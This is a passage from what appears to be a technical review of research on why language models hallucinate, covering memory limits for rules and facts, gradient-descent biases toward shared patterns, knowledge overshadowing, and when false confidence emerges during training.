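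Small and medium-sized models generally needed an intermediate mixture to keep false positives low, while larger models were less sensitive to the mixture. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the number of training facts fixed and compared 16, 256 and 6,400 rules. Models of the same size generally produced more false positives with 6,400 rules than with 16 or 256. Larger models again produced fewer, and the size at which false positives disappeared depended on the number of rules and the mixture.

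These results fit the theorem, but the counting method allows another explanation. The threshold must be low enough to accept every composite fact too, so a single badly learned one can lower it and let in many false atomic claims, even if the model has memorized the atomic facts well. That could explain why training on too few composite facts did harm.

Comparing rule counts is also complicated because the number of training examples per rule varied. With equal numbers of atomic and composite facts, each of the 16 rules had about 1,500 training examples, while each of the 6,400 rules had about four. The larger set probably was harder to learn and took more memory to store. Xu and colleagues describe the experiments as qualitative evidence, and they didn't measure how many bits the models used for rules, facts or the training sample.

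Their other theoretical analysis shows a worst case of the conflict. Facts are represented as numbers, with atomic facts scattered around 0 and composite facts around some other value $\theta$. The model is a bell curve of fixed width, and training can only move its centre. More composite facts in the training data pull the centre towards $\theta$, which improves recall of composite facts and worsens recall of atomic ones. To accept most facts of both kinds, the model has to accept a wide range of numbers around its centre, including false claims. If the two groups are two units apart and the curve has a standard deviation of one, the model accepts at least 68 percent of the false claims it generates, even with the best mixture of training data. However, this model has only one adjustable number to represent both kinds of fact, while real networks have many.

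### Rules and random labels in one network

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) examines how much the conflict shrinks in a richer model. In this model, each training example is a random list of numbers with the label +1 or −1. A fixed linear rule determines most of the labels, and coin flips determine the remaining fraction $\varepsilon$. The training data doesn't mark which labels came from the rule and which from coin flips. To do well, the network must apply the rule to new examples and also return the coin-flip labels of its training examples.

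During training, the coin flips are no different from noisy labels. The standard way to make a network ignore such noise is regularization, a penalty on large weights, but here the coin flips are the facts, so regularization would make the network forget them.

A linear classifier can't avoid the conflict between memorizing random labels and learning the rule. It recalls the random labels best with almost no regularization and learns the rule best with a moderate amount, and no setting does reasonably well on both. This makes sense because a classifier that had learned the true rule exactly would get half of the random labels wrong.

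Kernel methods, which in effect add a very large number of fixed nonlinear features, do better. For the kernels that Farné and colleagues analysed, performance depends on $\mu_1$, the strength of the linear part, which learns the rule, and $\mu_\star$, the strength of the nonlinear part, which can store exceptions. With squared error as the loss, the best regularization for learning the rule is $c\mu_1^2 - \mu_\star^2$, where $c = \pi/(2(1-\varepsilon)^2) - 1$ grows with $\varepsilon$, the share of random labels. If the result is zero or negative, the best penalty is vanishingly small, and at that setting any kernel with a nonlinear part recalls every random label. The conflict therefore disappears when $\mu_\star^2$ equals $c\mu_1^2$. This requires $\mu_\star^2$ to be 0.94 times $\mu_1^2$ if 10 percent of labels are random, and 5.3 times $\mu_1^2$ if half are. If the nonlinear part is weaker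 than this, the best regularization for the rule makes the model forget some facts, and if it is stronger, the model recalls every fact but learns the rule less well than it could.

Even the best of these kernels learns the rule more slowly than an ideal learner. Its error on new examples is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of training data, while an ideal learner's error is inversely proportional to the amount itself. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match the ideal rate and still remember the facts.

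They also tried networks that learn their own features, using photographs from CIFAR10. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels on 1,228 pictures of cars, a fifth of the training set. They froze each trained network's features and refitted only the final layer with different amounts of regularization. With random, untrained features, the model got a substantial fraction of the car labels wrong at the setting that was best for cats and dogs. A trained two-layer network got fewer wrong, and a trained four-layer network got every car label right at the setting where its error on new cats and dogs was lowest.

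The researchers caution that depth may not be the only reason for the improvement. The task may also have helped, because cars look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network that learns good features can handle them separately. Nothing about a birthday shows as clearly that no rule applies.

More importantly for noticing ignorance, these experiments measured only recall. The networks had to return the right label for cars they had seen, which needs less memory than also rejecting cars they hadn't. Nobody tested whether they could tell the two apart, and a classifier that outputs only +1 or −1 would label a new car too. The four-layer network shows that learning a rule need not push facts out of memory, but the car experiment doesn't test Xu and colleagues' bound, which concerns the extra memory needed to reject what was never stored.

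### Rare cases and exceptions

Learning general patterns can require memory for individual examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, observes that many kinds of data have a long tail of rare subgroups, such as unusual species photographed from unusual angles. A training set of $n$ examples will contain many subgroups only once. Some of these are so rare that they will probably never appear again. Others each make up about one in $n$ of all cases, and together they are common enough that ignoring them would noticeably raise the error on new data.

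A learner that has seen only one example of a subgroup can't tell whether that example is useful or useless. If it also can't work out the label from other examples, it can get the useful cases right only by memorizing the labels of the useless ones too.

Feldman gives a numerical example with 50,000 training examples drawn from a population of 50,000 subgroups, where the frequency of the $i$-th most common subgroup is proportional to $1/i$. About 17 percent of the training examples are the only one from their subgroup. With ten equally common classes, the best achievable error rate is about 15 percent, and a learner that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

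By his definition, a learner has memorized an example's label if it usually gets the label right after training on the full data set but usually gets it wrong after training on the same data without that example. Atomic facts are the clearest case, because a learner can't infer them from the rest of the data.

Feldman's argument implies that a model can generalize well while keeping traces of individual training examples, at least for rare cases. But such a trace may be no more than a correct answer on that example. A classifier that has memorized its only training picture of a rare bird still confidently labels a bird from a subgroup that wasn't in its training data.

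Rules and memorized exceptions can also rely on the same mechanisms within a model. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit addition, with wrong answers for 5 percent of the sums, and on questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", also with some wrong answers. The models learned to answer new questions correctly and still reproduced nearly all of the wrong answers in their training data.

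When the addition model reproduced a wrong answer, it still worked out at least part of the right one. The researchers read the first digit of the answer from the model's intermediate layers. At the second-to-last layer, they found the correct digit for about half of the memorized wrong sums and the memorized digit for only about a tenth. At the last layer, the memorized digit had replaced the correct one for almost all of these sums.

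In the question-answering model, the components needed for correct reasoning appeared to be a subset of those needed for the memorized errors. Erasing the internal representation of the intermediate person (Adam's mentor, in the example) made the model worse at reproducing wrong answers, although it could in principle have stored each answer without identifying the mentor.

Du and colleagues traced some of the addition errors to individual neurons. One neuron normally responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000. After the model memorized the wrong answer 6108 for 3536 + 4028 (the correct sum is 7564), the neuron's activation on that problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its general pattern of responses stayed much the same. When they restored the neurons' earlier activations in the upper layers, most of the memorized errors disappeared and the model could still add.

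If larger models store exceptions in this way, an exception adds a small correction to the rule and doesn't need a separate mechanism. The correction is also an instance-level trace. But a fact that follows the rule needs no correction. If Ivo lived in Lima and spoke Quechua, the model would need to store a correction for him. It would need none for Ana's Spanish, so this mechanism wouldn't distinguish her from someone whose language the training text never gave.

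### How training spends the memory

The bounds don't show whether gradient descent, the usual training method, divides memory between rules and facts in the most useful way. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that it seems to come close in one respect. They trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies, then tested whether the models could complete sentences about birth dates, employers and other details.

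A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 10 to 25 percent of the training data, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30 percent. For a 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies, accuracy was near zero when biographies made up 30 percent of the data and 80 percent when they made up 40 percent. Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20 percent of the data, the smaller model's accuracy was still near zero after it had seen each one about 3,000 times.

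Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing how much a little more capacity lowers the loss in each use. Let $r$ be the biographies' share of the data and $p$ the frequency of each fact within them. Using one more bit of capacity to store a fact lowers the overall loss by $rp$. If the loss on web text falls with capacity $M$ as $A M^{-\alpha}$, using that bit for web text lowers the overall loss by $(1-r)\,\alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}$. A model that minimizes its loss learns the facts only once the first quantity exceeds the second. Larger models have already learned the patterns in web text that reduce the loss most, so rarer facts become worth learning. The frequency that a fact needs should fall in proportion to $1/M^{\alpha+1}$. In their tests the predicted exponent was 1.28 and the measured one was 1.15. At the measured exponent, doubling the size of the model cuts the required frequency by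 a factor of about 2.2.

In this account, models tend to learn rules over facts because each rule usually applies to many examples, not because rules have special priority. Common patterns can crowd out a rare rule just as they can a rare fact. When the researchers replaced the biographies with examples of how to calculate the slope of a line, the models again learned almost nothing below a threshold.

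When learning rules does leave too little room for facts, a model may still produce an answer. Guo and Li cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2025) with 400,000 invented profiles. For people who appeared only four times in training, a model with about 253 million parameters was right about 40 percent of the time, while one with 7.2 million was almost always wrong. The smaller model's profiles were grammatical but false, so it had learned how a profile should read but not the facts about these people.

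Other results suggest that training wastes memory. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) show that when the training data contain more facts than a model can hold, it recalls fewer than its capacity allows, especially if some facts are much more common than others. They removed some of the facts and evened out the frequencies of the rest. A 110-million-parameter model trained from scratch on Wikipedia text then memorized 1.3 times as many facts, matching a model with ten times as many parameters trained on all the data.

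Gu and colleagues found something similar with their 1.28 million biographies. Accuracy was near zero when the model trained on all of them, but 39.8 percent when it trained on a random 56 percent. At 62.5 percent, each biography was again too rare, and accuracy fell back to near zero.

Even presenting the same facts in a second format can use up memory. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), a model trained on biographies of 15,000 invented people recalled 83.8 percent of the facts. Recall fell to 18.8 percent when the training data presented the same facts both as biographies and as questions and answers. The second format added no new facts, so a model that stored facts efficiently would have needed little extra memory for it.

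A trained model may therefore have much less memory for atomic facts than its size and rules would allow, and changing the training data might recover some of the missing memory without losing any rules. But these studies of training data measured how many facts the models recalled, not whether the recovered memory also made them better at rejecting false claims.

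## Why does a learned rule answer confidently where no fact was learned?

A shortage of memory can explain why a model lacks a fact, but not why it then gives one particular wrong answer with confidence instead of spreading its probability over all the possible ones. Huang and colleagues trace this behaviour to gradient descent. When the training data leave some of a model's weights undetermined, gradient descent can fill them in with whatever pattern the other examples share.

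### Facts for everyone, implications for a few

Their main experiment used 100 invented people in five groups of 20. The people in each group shared one fact and its implication, such as living in Paris and speaking French. The training data included the fact for all 100 people, but the implication for only four in each group. The test covered the implications for the other 80.

Of the five associations, only the one between cities and languages holds in the real world. Another paired the same cities with the wrong languages, so that people in Paris spoke Mandarin. The remaining three linked countries of birth to programming languages, professions to disliked colours, and sports to music.

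The researchers ranked ten candidate answers (the five facts and the five implications) by the probability the model gave them, and recorded the rank of the paired implication, counting from 0. A model that had learned only that the answer should be a language would rank the five languages first in random order, so the paired implication's average rank would be 2.

| Model | City, true language | City, wrong language | Country, code | Profession, colour | Sport, music |
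|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All five models did almost perfectly on the true association, probably because they already knew it from pretraining. On the four invented associations, 17 of the 20 averages were better than guessing. A second test used 500 real names and paired ten birthplaces with ten sports at random. The average ranks ranged from 0.68 to 3.30, compared with 4.5 for guessing among the sports.

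These figures probably overstate how readily models form such links, because the researchers tried six learning rates for each model and association and reported the one with the best test rank. Ranks are also a poor measure of confidence, since an answer can rank first out of ten with a probability of 15 percent. The evidence on confidence comes from a much smaller model.

### Two ways to fill in a blank

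Huang and colleagues analysed a transformer with a single attention layer and no feed-forward network. If its attention is fixed, the model amounts to a table of numbers, with a row for each possible answer and a column for each person and each relation. To score "French" as Kim's language, the model takes the French row and adds the entry in Kim's column to the entry in the "speaks" column. If the training text never gives Kim's language, no example favours one language over another in Kim's column.

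They compared two versions of this model. One stores the table directly, while the other stores two matrices and multiplies them to get the table, as real transformers do with their output and value matrices. Given enough width, both versions can hold the same tables. But when they trained both on the same data, only the two-matrix version learned to supply the missing implications.

Many different tables fit the training data perfectly. The researchers prove that gradient descent heads towards a small one, among all the tables that give each trained answer a lead of at least 1 over every wrong answer. The two versions differ in what counts as small. (For the two-matrix version, the proof guarantees only a point that meets the standard conditions for an optimum.)

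For a single matrix, the size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Every nonzero entry adds to it separately, so an entry that isn't needed to fit the training data goes to zero.

With two matrices, the size is the nuclear norm. Any table is a sum of patterns, each a single row repeated down the table and multiplied by a different number each time. The overall strengths of these patterns are the table's singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. A low-rank table, which is built from a few shared patterns, therefore tends to have a small nuclear norm for the amount it stores. The nuclear norm arises because a pattern of strength $\sigma$ can be stored with a strength of only $\sqrt{\sigma}$ in each of the two matrices. The sum of their squared entries then grows with $\sigma$, whereas in a single matrix it would grow with $\sigma^2$.

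A small example shows the effect. Suppose four people live in Paris and the training text says that one of them, Ben, speaks French. It doesn't give a language for Kim or the other two. With one row per person and columns for Paris and French, the table is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&x\\1&x\\1&x\end{pmatrix}$$

where $x$ is the value that training leaves open. The squared Frobenius norm is $5+3x^2$, which is smallest at $x=0$. The squared nuclear norm is $5+3x^2+2\sqrt{3}\,|1-x|$. The extra term penalizes the other three rows for differing from Ben's, and it moves the minimum to $x=1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58.

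| Value in the blank cells | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 2.91 |
| 0.58 | 2.45 | 2.73 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

So one measure of size leaves the blanks empty, and the other fills them with a weaker copy of Ben's entry.

### Twenty languages, one example of each

The full theorem gives the same number. If the training data state the implication for $m_{\text{train}}$ people in each group and omit it for $m_{\text{test}}$, then in the two-matrix solution the paired answer leads every other answer by at least

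$$\min\left(\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}},\ 1\right)$$

Huang and colleagues tested a case with 20 cities, 20 languages and four residents per city, one of whom had a stated language. For the 60 people without one, the model's answer leads the other languages by at least $\sqrt{1/3}$, or 0.58, compared with 1 for trained answers. In the single-matrix solution, that lead is exactly 0. A further theorem shows that when the attention weights are also trained, the single-matrix version gives all 20 languages the same probability, at most 5 percent each.

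The lead of 0.58 grows along with the others as training continues. When trained answers lead by 10, the softmax function gives them a probability of at least 99.8 percent, and the untrained answers, which then lead by 5.8, get at least 89 percent. When trained answers lead by 20, the untrained ones get more than 99.9 percent. In the experiment, the two-matrix model's loss on the missing implications fell to about zero, which means it was nearly certain of them.

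The single-matrix model, which Huang and colleagues describe as failing to generalize, makes its ignorance easier to notice. For Kim, it gives each of 20 languages a probability of 5 percent, so a reader can tell that it never learned which one Kim speaks. The two-matrix model gives French for Kim with nearly the same certainty as for Ben, so its output doesn't show that it learned Ben's language but not Kim's.

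Very little data is enough to cause this. If the text gave a language for only one resident in 100, the guaranteed lead would still be about 0.1, and enough training would turn that lead into near certainty.

### Evidence from larger models

The theorems cover only one-layer models, but other researchers have found similar behaviour in larger ones. Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, studied LLaMA-3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They put thousands of words in place of X in "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of". A single linear formula, fitted on half of the words, predicted the country scores from the city scores for the other half. The formula also predicted what happened when the models learned something new. Teaching a model that someone lives in Paris made France more likely as the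 country. Teaching it that someone lives in Indianapolis wrongly made India more likely, because the same formula linked Indianapolis more strongly to India than to the USA.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, varied the strength of the rule. They invented 20,000 people and let surnames determine attributes such as birthplace with probability $\rho$, choosing the attributes at random otherwise. They trained models on half the people and tested several ways of detecting made-up answers, including output probabilities and probes. Some methods worked well when surnames carried no information, but most had lost much of their accuracy when $\rho$ was 0.9.

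Their theory has two kinds of model that resemble Huang and colleagues' pair. The inputs fall into two regions, one where 99 percent of the labels follow a rule and one where the labels are coin flips. One is a kernel model that fits every training example and still generalizes well. On unseen inputs, it is close to undecided in the coin-flip region, but its confidence in the rule region is about 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Flagging inputs with confidence below 0.9 would therefore catch the unseen ones in the coin-flip region and miss those in the rule region. The other is a kernel model that responds only to near-exact matches, which makes unseen inputs easy to detect in both regions, but it barely generalizes.

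In this theory, learning a rule hides gaps in a model's knowledge only where the rule applies. The same model can be confident about the birthplace of a stranger whose surname ends in "kov" and properly unsure about that stranger's phone number. The theorem also allows a threshold between 0.98 and 1, because the model returns its training labels exactly, but this range shrinks to nothing as the rule becomes perfect.

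Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in four widely used models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, using factual questions. They couldn't measure a rule's strength directly, so they counted how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The more often these things appeared together, the more confident the models were and the more consistently they repeated the answer. For the two smaller open models, most detection methods did little better than chance on the questions where these things appeared together most often.

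### When common patterns displace rare facts

Rules can also displace facts that, unlike Kim's language, were in the training data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models on pairs of statements that shared most of their wording but had different answers, with one kind much more common than the other. They call it knowledge overshadowing when a model asked about the rare case gives the answer that belongs to the common one. None of the training statements contradicted each other, so the models weren't repeating errors in the data.

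The rate here is how often a model gave the common answer to the rare question, divided by how often it gave that answer to the common question. For questions about when an event happened, Llama-2-7B's rate was 45.7 percent when common statements outnumbered rare ones by 10 to 1, and 70.5 percent at 100 to 1. With random token sequences in place of real sentences, the rate rose from 78.5 to 100 percent.

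Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, then fitted a formula to models that they trained from scratch:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log(P/P_c)$$

$R$ is the rate just described, $P$ is the number of common statements per rare one, and $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants. Each tenfold increase in $P$ raises $R$ by the same number of percentage points. Formulas of the same form describe the effects of model size and of relative length, which is the length of the whole prompt relative to that of the words that set the rare case apart. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" distinguishes the prompt from more common ones about North Korea, and a model answered "Kim Jong Un". The formulas predicted the rates of fine-tuned models with an average relative error of 8 percent.

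The formula fits some of the 2024 figures less closely. A straight line between Llama-2-7B's rates at 10 to 1 and 100 to 1 gives 56 percent at 25 to 1 and 63 percent at 50 to 1, but the measured rates were 50 and 59 percent. The formula must also fail at some point, because the rate can't keep rising once the common answer has fully replaced the rare one.

Both papers report that overshadowing increases with model size. This is hard to reconcile with Gu and colleagues' finding that larger models learn rarer facts, and the 2024 evidence for the increase is mixed. Most of the 2024 comparisons are between models from different families. Within the Pythia family, on random sequences, the average overshadowing rate was 77.3 percent for the smallest model (160 million parameters) and 82.1 percent for the largest (2.8 billion). At a ratio of 100 to 1, however, the smallest model had the higher rate,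 at 95.8 percent compared with 92.7 percent for the largest.

Another result fits Huang and colleagues' analysis better. In the 2024 experiments, stronger weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, increased both overshadowing and a measure of how well the model generalized. When a model multiplies two matrices, penalizing their squared entries favours a product with a small nuclear norm. Weight decay would therefore strengthen the same bias toward shared patterns that produced an answer about Kim's language.

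### Is this compression?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models show more overshadowing because they compress more, but they didn't measure compression. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) doesn't provide a more direct test, despite its title. Krestnikov trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In an early version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that models prefer whichever set of answers has the shorter description, but withdrew that claim in the revised version.

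The original argument relied on testing whether a model preferred the correct solution to one particular wrong one. If half the training solutions are wrong and the errors take ten forms, a model that only copies the frequencies in its training data gives half its probability to the correct solution and divides the other half among the ten errors, so the correct solution easily beats any one of them. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with all possible errors together, a measure on which copying frequencies scores 50 percent. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59 percent. With errors that all followed one consistent false rule, it scored 49 percent, so it did not prefer the correct solutions to the consistent errors.

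To test for compression, he varied how many constants a false rule had to store. If models favour short descriptions, the correct solution's share should rise as the false rule gets longer. Instead, it fell from 55.6 percent with one constant to 51.3 percent with 64. The share did depend on whether the model could learn to predict which error would appear. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 54.9 percent against unpredictable errors and 43.4 percent against predictable ones. Predictable errors also take less space to store, so a preference for compressible answers could produce this difference, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

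In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that saving bits is the full explanation. They trained models to memorize the links of a graph, which a plain lookup table could store. The models instead represented the graph's points as vectors whose distances from each other reflected the graph's overall shape, including relations between points that had never appeared together. They did this even when the arrangement was no more compact than the lookup table. The researchers warn that a model with this kind of memory may hallucinate associations.

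These results support the claim that gradient descent favours structure that examples share. Such structure often saves memory but doesn't have to, so the results don't establish that models choose the shortest description. In Huang and colleagues' proof, for example, training minimizes the nuclear norm, which isn't a count of bits.

### Was the inference unreasonable?

The models arguably did nothing wrong. In the experiment with 100 people, all four stated examples agreed within each of the five groups. A statistician who knew nothing else would also bet that the next person fits the pattern. Huang and colleagues call the answers hallucinations because birthplaces don't cause people to choose programming languages, but the people are invented, so there is no fact about which language they use that could prove the answers false.

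This is a fair defence of the answer, and for the large models it may be a fair defence of their confidence too. It doesn't justify the two-matrix model's confidence in the case with 20 cities. That model became nearly certain that neighbours speak the same language, but the training data contained no evidence for this, because it stated a language for only one resident of each city, and all 20 languages were different.

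Even if a model's 95 percent confidence in the answer "French" is well calibrated, it doesn't show whether the model read about Kim or inferred the answer from what it read about Paris. That difference matters to someone deciding whether to check the answer.

### What would mark an answer as inferred?

Inferred answers might differ from trained ones inside the model even when the output shows no difference. In the two-matrix model, the scores could differ because the guaranteed lead is 0.58 for an inferred language and 1 for a trained one, though the softmax turns both into near certainty. Once the text states the language of half the residents, the guaranteed lead reaches 1 for everybody, so the difference in scores may disappear too.

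Larger models might compute a guess differently from a recalled fact. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may know the fact or may be guessing from a Swedish-sounding name. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) built separate test sets for these cases with GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. Recalled facts depended most on feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the position of the person's name. Guesses from surface cues depended more on late layers at the end of the prompt, even when the model gave the same answer across several phrasings.

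However, the people in the first set were well known and those in the second were invented, so the different routes may reflect unfamiliar names rather than inference itself. Cheang and colleagues' attempt to train a model to refuse also suggests this. The model learned to decline in 82 percent of cases where its error had little connection to the subject, but in only 33 percent of cases where the error drew on real associations, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago, and so resembled correct recall inside the network.

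One can test a model from the outside by removing part of the question. If a model names the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio as a famous African researcher in machine learning, and gives the same answer without the word "African", then that word didn't affect the answer. Zhang and colleagues used this idea to predict overshadowing before the model answered, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of up to 82 percent. The test detects conditions that don't affect the answer, so it wouldn't expose the inference about Kim, which uses every word of the question.

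Recording whose language was stated wouldn't take much memory. With 20 cities, recording which of the four residents in each city had a stated language takes 2 bits per city, or 40 bits in all, while recording where all 80 people live takes about 346. But the usual training loss doesn't reward keeping those 40 bits, because the rule alone can predict every language stated in the text.

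## When in training does false confidence appear?

A model can become falsely confident even when its training data contain no pattern to extend. Zucchet and colleagues trained transformers on biographies of invented people, choosing every detail independently at random so that no detail could help predict another. Throughout training, they tested the models on people who were not in the training data. The models were suitably uncertain about these people at first, but became overconfident soon after they began to learn about individuals in the training data.

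### Six facts per person

Each biography gave a person's date of birth, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current location. Each attribute had 25 sentence patterns. For each person, the researchers held back five patterns per attribute for testing and shuffled the order of the sentences. The name always came before the detail, so predicting the detail amounted to answering a question about the person. The standard model had 8 layers and 44 million non-embedding parameters, and it trained on biographies of 64,000 people.

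The researchers scored the model by its attribute loss, which is $-\ln p$ averaged over the six attributes, where $p is the probability the model gives to the correct value. A model that knows nothing about individuals can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the 800 cities, 200 universities, 100 fields of study, 500 employers and roughly 74,000 dates. The resulting loss, the no-knowledge baseline, is about 6.8, which is equivalent to giving each correct value a probability of 1 in 900.

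A loss below the baseline for people in the training data means the model has learned something about them, while a loss above it for strangers means the model favours some values without reason. For example, even odds over 100 fields of study give a loss of 4.6. If the model instead gave one field a probability of 80 percent, its average loss on strangers would rise to 6.1, because that field would be wrong 99 times in 100.

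### The plateau

In a very short opening phase, the model learns which values occur and how often. The loss then plateaus at the baseline for a long stretch before the model begins to connect people with their details. For $N$ people, the plateau ended after about $0.43\,N^{0.81}$ training steps, or about 3,400 of the 16,000 steps for 64,000 people. Doubling the population makes the plateau about 75 percent longer. The same phases appeared at other learning rates, in models with up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent network.

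The loss hardly moves during the plateau, but the model's attention changes. To recall a detail, the later layers have to fetch information from the person's name. Early in training, they attend mostly to the words that indicate the attribute, such as "holds a degree in". Zucchet and colleagues saved one model's attention patterns at several stages and made new models use them while training from scratch. A new model had no plateau if the patterns came from after the first model's plateau. If they came from the first 1,000 steps, it learned more slowly than it did with an untrained network's patterns.

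During the plateau, the model handles questions about strangers well. When asked where a stranger studied, it spreads its probability over all 200 universities, which is right because it has no information about that person. But it gives the same response for people whose biographies appeared many times in training. Its confidence is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish these people from strangers.

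### Strangers after the plateau

Shortly after the plateau ended, the loss on 16,000 people absent from the training data rose above the baseline. Zucchet and colleagues leave open which people in the training data influence the model's predictions about these strangers. People who share part of a stranger's name are plausible candidates. The researchers used 900 first names, so about 70 of the 64,000 people shared each one, and a stranger's name partly matches many names the model has learned.

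The researchers drew the details at random, so no inference about a stranger could beat chance. By contrast, one could defend the guess that Kim speaks French on the grounds that Kim's neighbours do.

The result also complicates the idea that learning rules causes false confidence. The model was well calibrated about people it hadn't seen in training when it had learned only general statistics, and it became falsely confident as it began to memorize individuals. But retrieving stored details from a name is itself a general procedure, which the model applies to every name, even unfamiliar ones. Because the facts in this experiment follow no pattern, this procedure is probably the rule that hides the gaps in the model's knowledge.

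The model was still less confident about strangers than about people it knew. On average, it gave its top token a lower probability, and its distribution was flatter. Zucchet and colleagues plot this gap without stating its size, and conclude that such hallucinations are detectable "to some extent". The two groups may overlap heavily, so a difference in averages doesn't show how many strangers a confidence threshold would identify. The averages also include every token of a value, even those that follow from the one before, as "York" follows from "New". The model should be confident about those tokens whether or not it knows the person, so the gap at the first token is probably wider than the plotted one.

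The researchers suggest that the gap might shrink if a model of fixed size had to store more people, because its internal representations of their names would be closer together. They haven't fully tested this, but in one variation they gradually increased the population during training, and the gap barely changed.

### Varied wording and lookup by name

Whether a model learns to recall facts about a person from their name depends on how the training text presents those facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on 100,000 invented biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 percent of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence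 order, accuracy rose to 96.6 percent.

They traced the failure with probes. In the model that had seen one biography per person, a probe placed after the name could not predict the employer better than guessing. The employer became predictable only just before its name appeared, once the model had processed the other details. The model had in effect learned that someone born on a certain date who studied at a certain university works at a certain company. In the model that had seen five shuffled versions, the probe could predict all six details almost perfectly before any of them had appeared.

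A text can leave a trace in a model's weights that is useless for answering questions. The model trained on one biography per person had stored every biography, but it still gave wrong answers about most of the people. Its fine-tuning data contained only answers, with no examples of declining to answer.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that varied biographies for some people made facts about others easier to extract, even though the others had only one biography each. This suggests that the models learn one lookup procedure and use it for everybody. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, the plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. A model trained on real text may therefore learn the lookup from famous people long before it learns facts about most other people, and it could be overconfident about those people until then.

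In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied the effect of varied contexts in a much smaller setting. They inserted 100 pairs of tokens, which served as facts, into random sequences from ten templates. Each pair appeared in one to nine of the templates during training and was tested in the others. More variety slowed learning, but models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates often couldn't recall it in a new one, however long they trained. The exception was a design in which facts always occupied the same positions. After about 3,000 steps, a moderate amount of variety gave the best recall, but by 16,000 steps the models with the most variety had caught up.

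Variety can also come later in training. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, first made models memorize bare pairs such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a new, meaningless token. They then fine-tuned the models on half of the pairs with an ordinary question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" For the other half, the average probability of the correct answer to that kind of question rose from 0.18 to 0.79 after one pass through the data. In one test, they fine-tuned a model on only one question, about the author of a single book. After eight passes over it, the model answered differently worded questions about 100 memorized books with 76 percent accuracy.

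None of these three studies of wording reports a test on unknown entities. Allen-Zhu and Li asked only about people with biographies, Behnia and colleagues placed known facts in new contexts, and Wu and colleagues asked about pairs that the model had memorized. It is therefore unclear whether varied wording increases false confidence about unknown entities, perhaps by strengthening the lookup, or reduces it, perhaps by giving known names more distinct representations.

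A side result from Wu and colleagues gives some reason for concern. They gave the model a memorized name followed by small talk about the weather or the weekend. The memorized answer appeared in 3 percent of replies before the model was fine-tuned on questions and in 26 percent afterwards. Learning to retrieve the answer had made the model more likely to produce it when nobody had asked for it.

In the other test, researchers took a model that had memorized 100 pairs of mothers and children and fine-tuned it on the claim, for 50 of the pairs, that one person was abusing the other. The model then made the same accusation about the remaining 50, much as other models inferred that Raul codes in Java, although nothing in its training had stated this about them. It still answered the original questions about mothers correctly, so it had retained what it learned about these people.

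### Adding new people later

False confidence also matters when someone tries to teach a trained model new facts. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on between 1,000 and 16,000 new people. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original 64,000 collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. Adding more people at once did more damage. The model partly recovered with longer training, and mixing in old biographies reduced the loss of knowledge but didn't prevent the initial drop.

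One possible explanation for part of the difficulty is that the model starts with confident guesses about the new people and has to unlearn them first. This is plausible because the log loss produces large corrections when a model is confidently wrong. The attention patterns stayed stable during fine-tuning, and a small feed-forward network without attention reproduced the same behaviour. Fine-tuning therefore seems to damage the stored associations but not the lookup.

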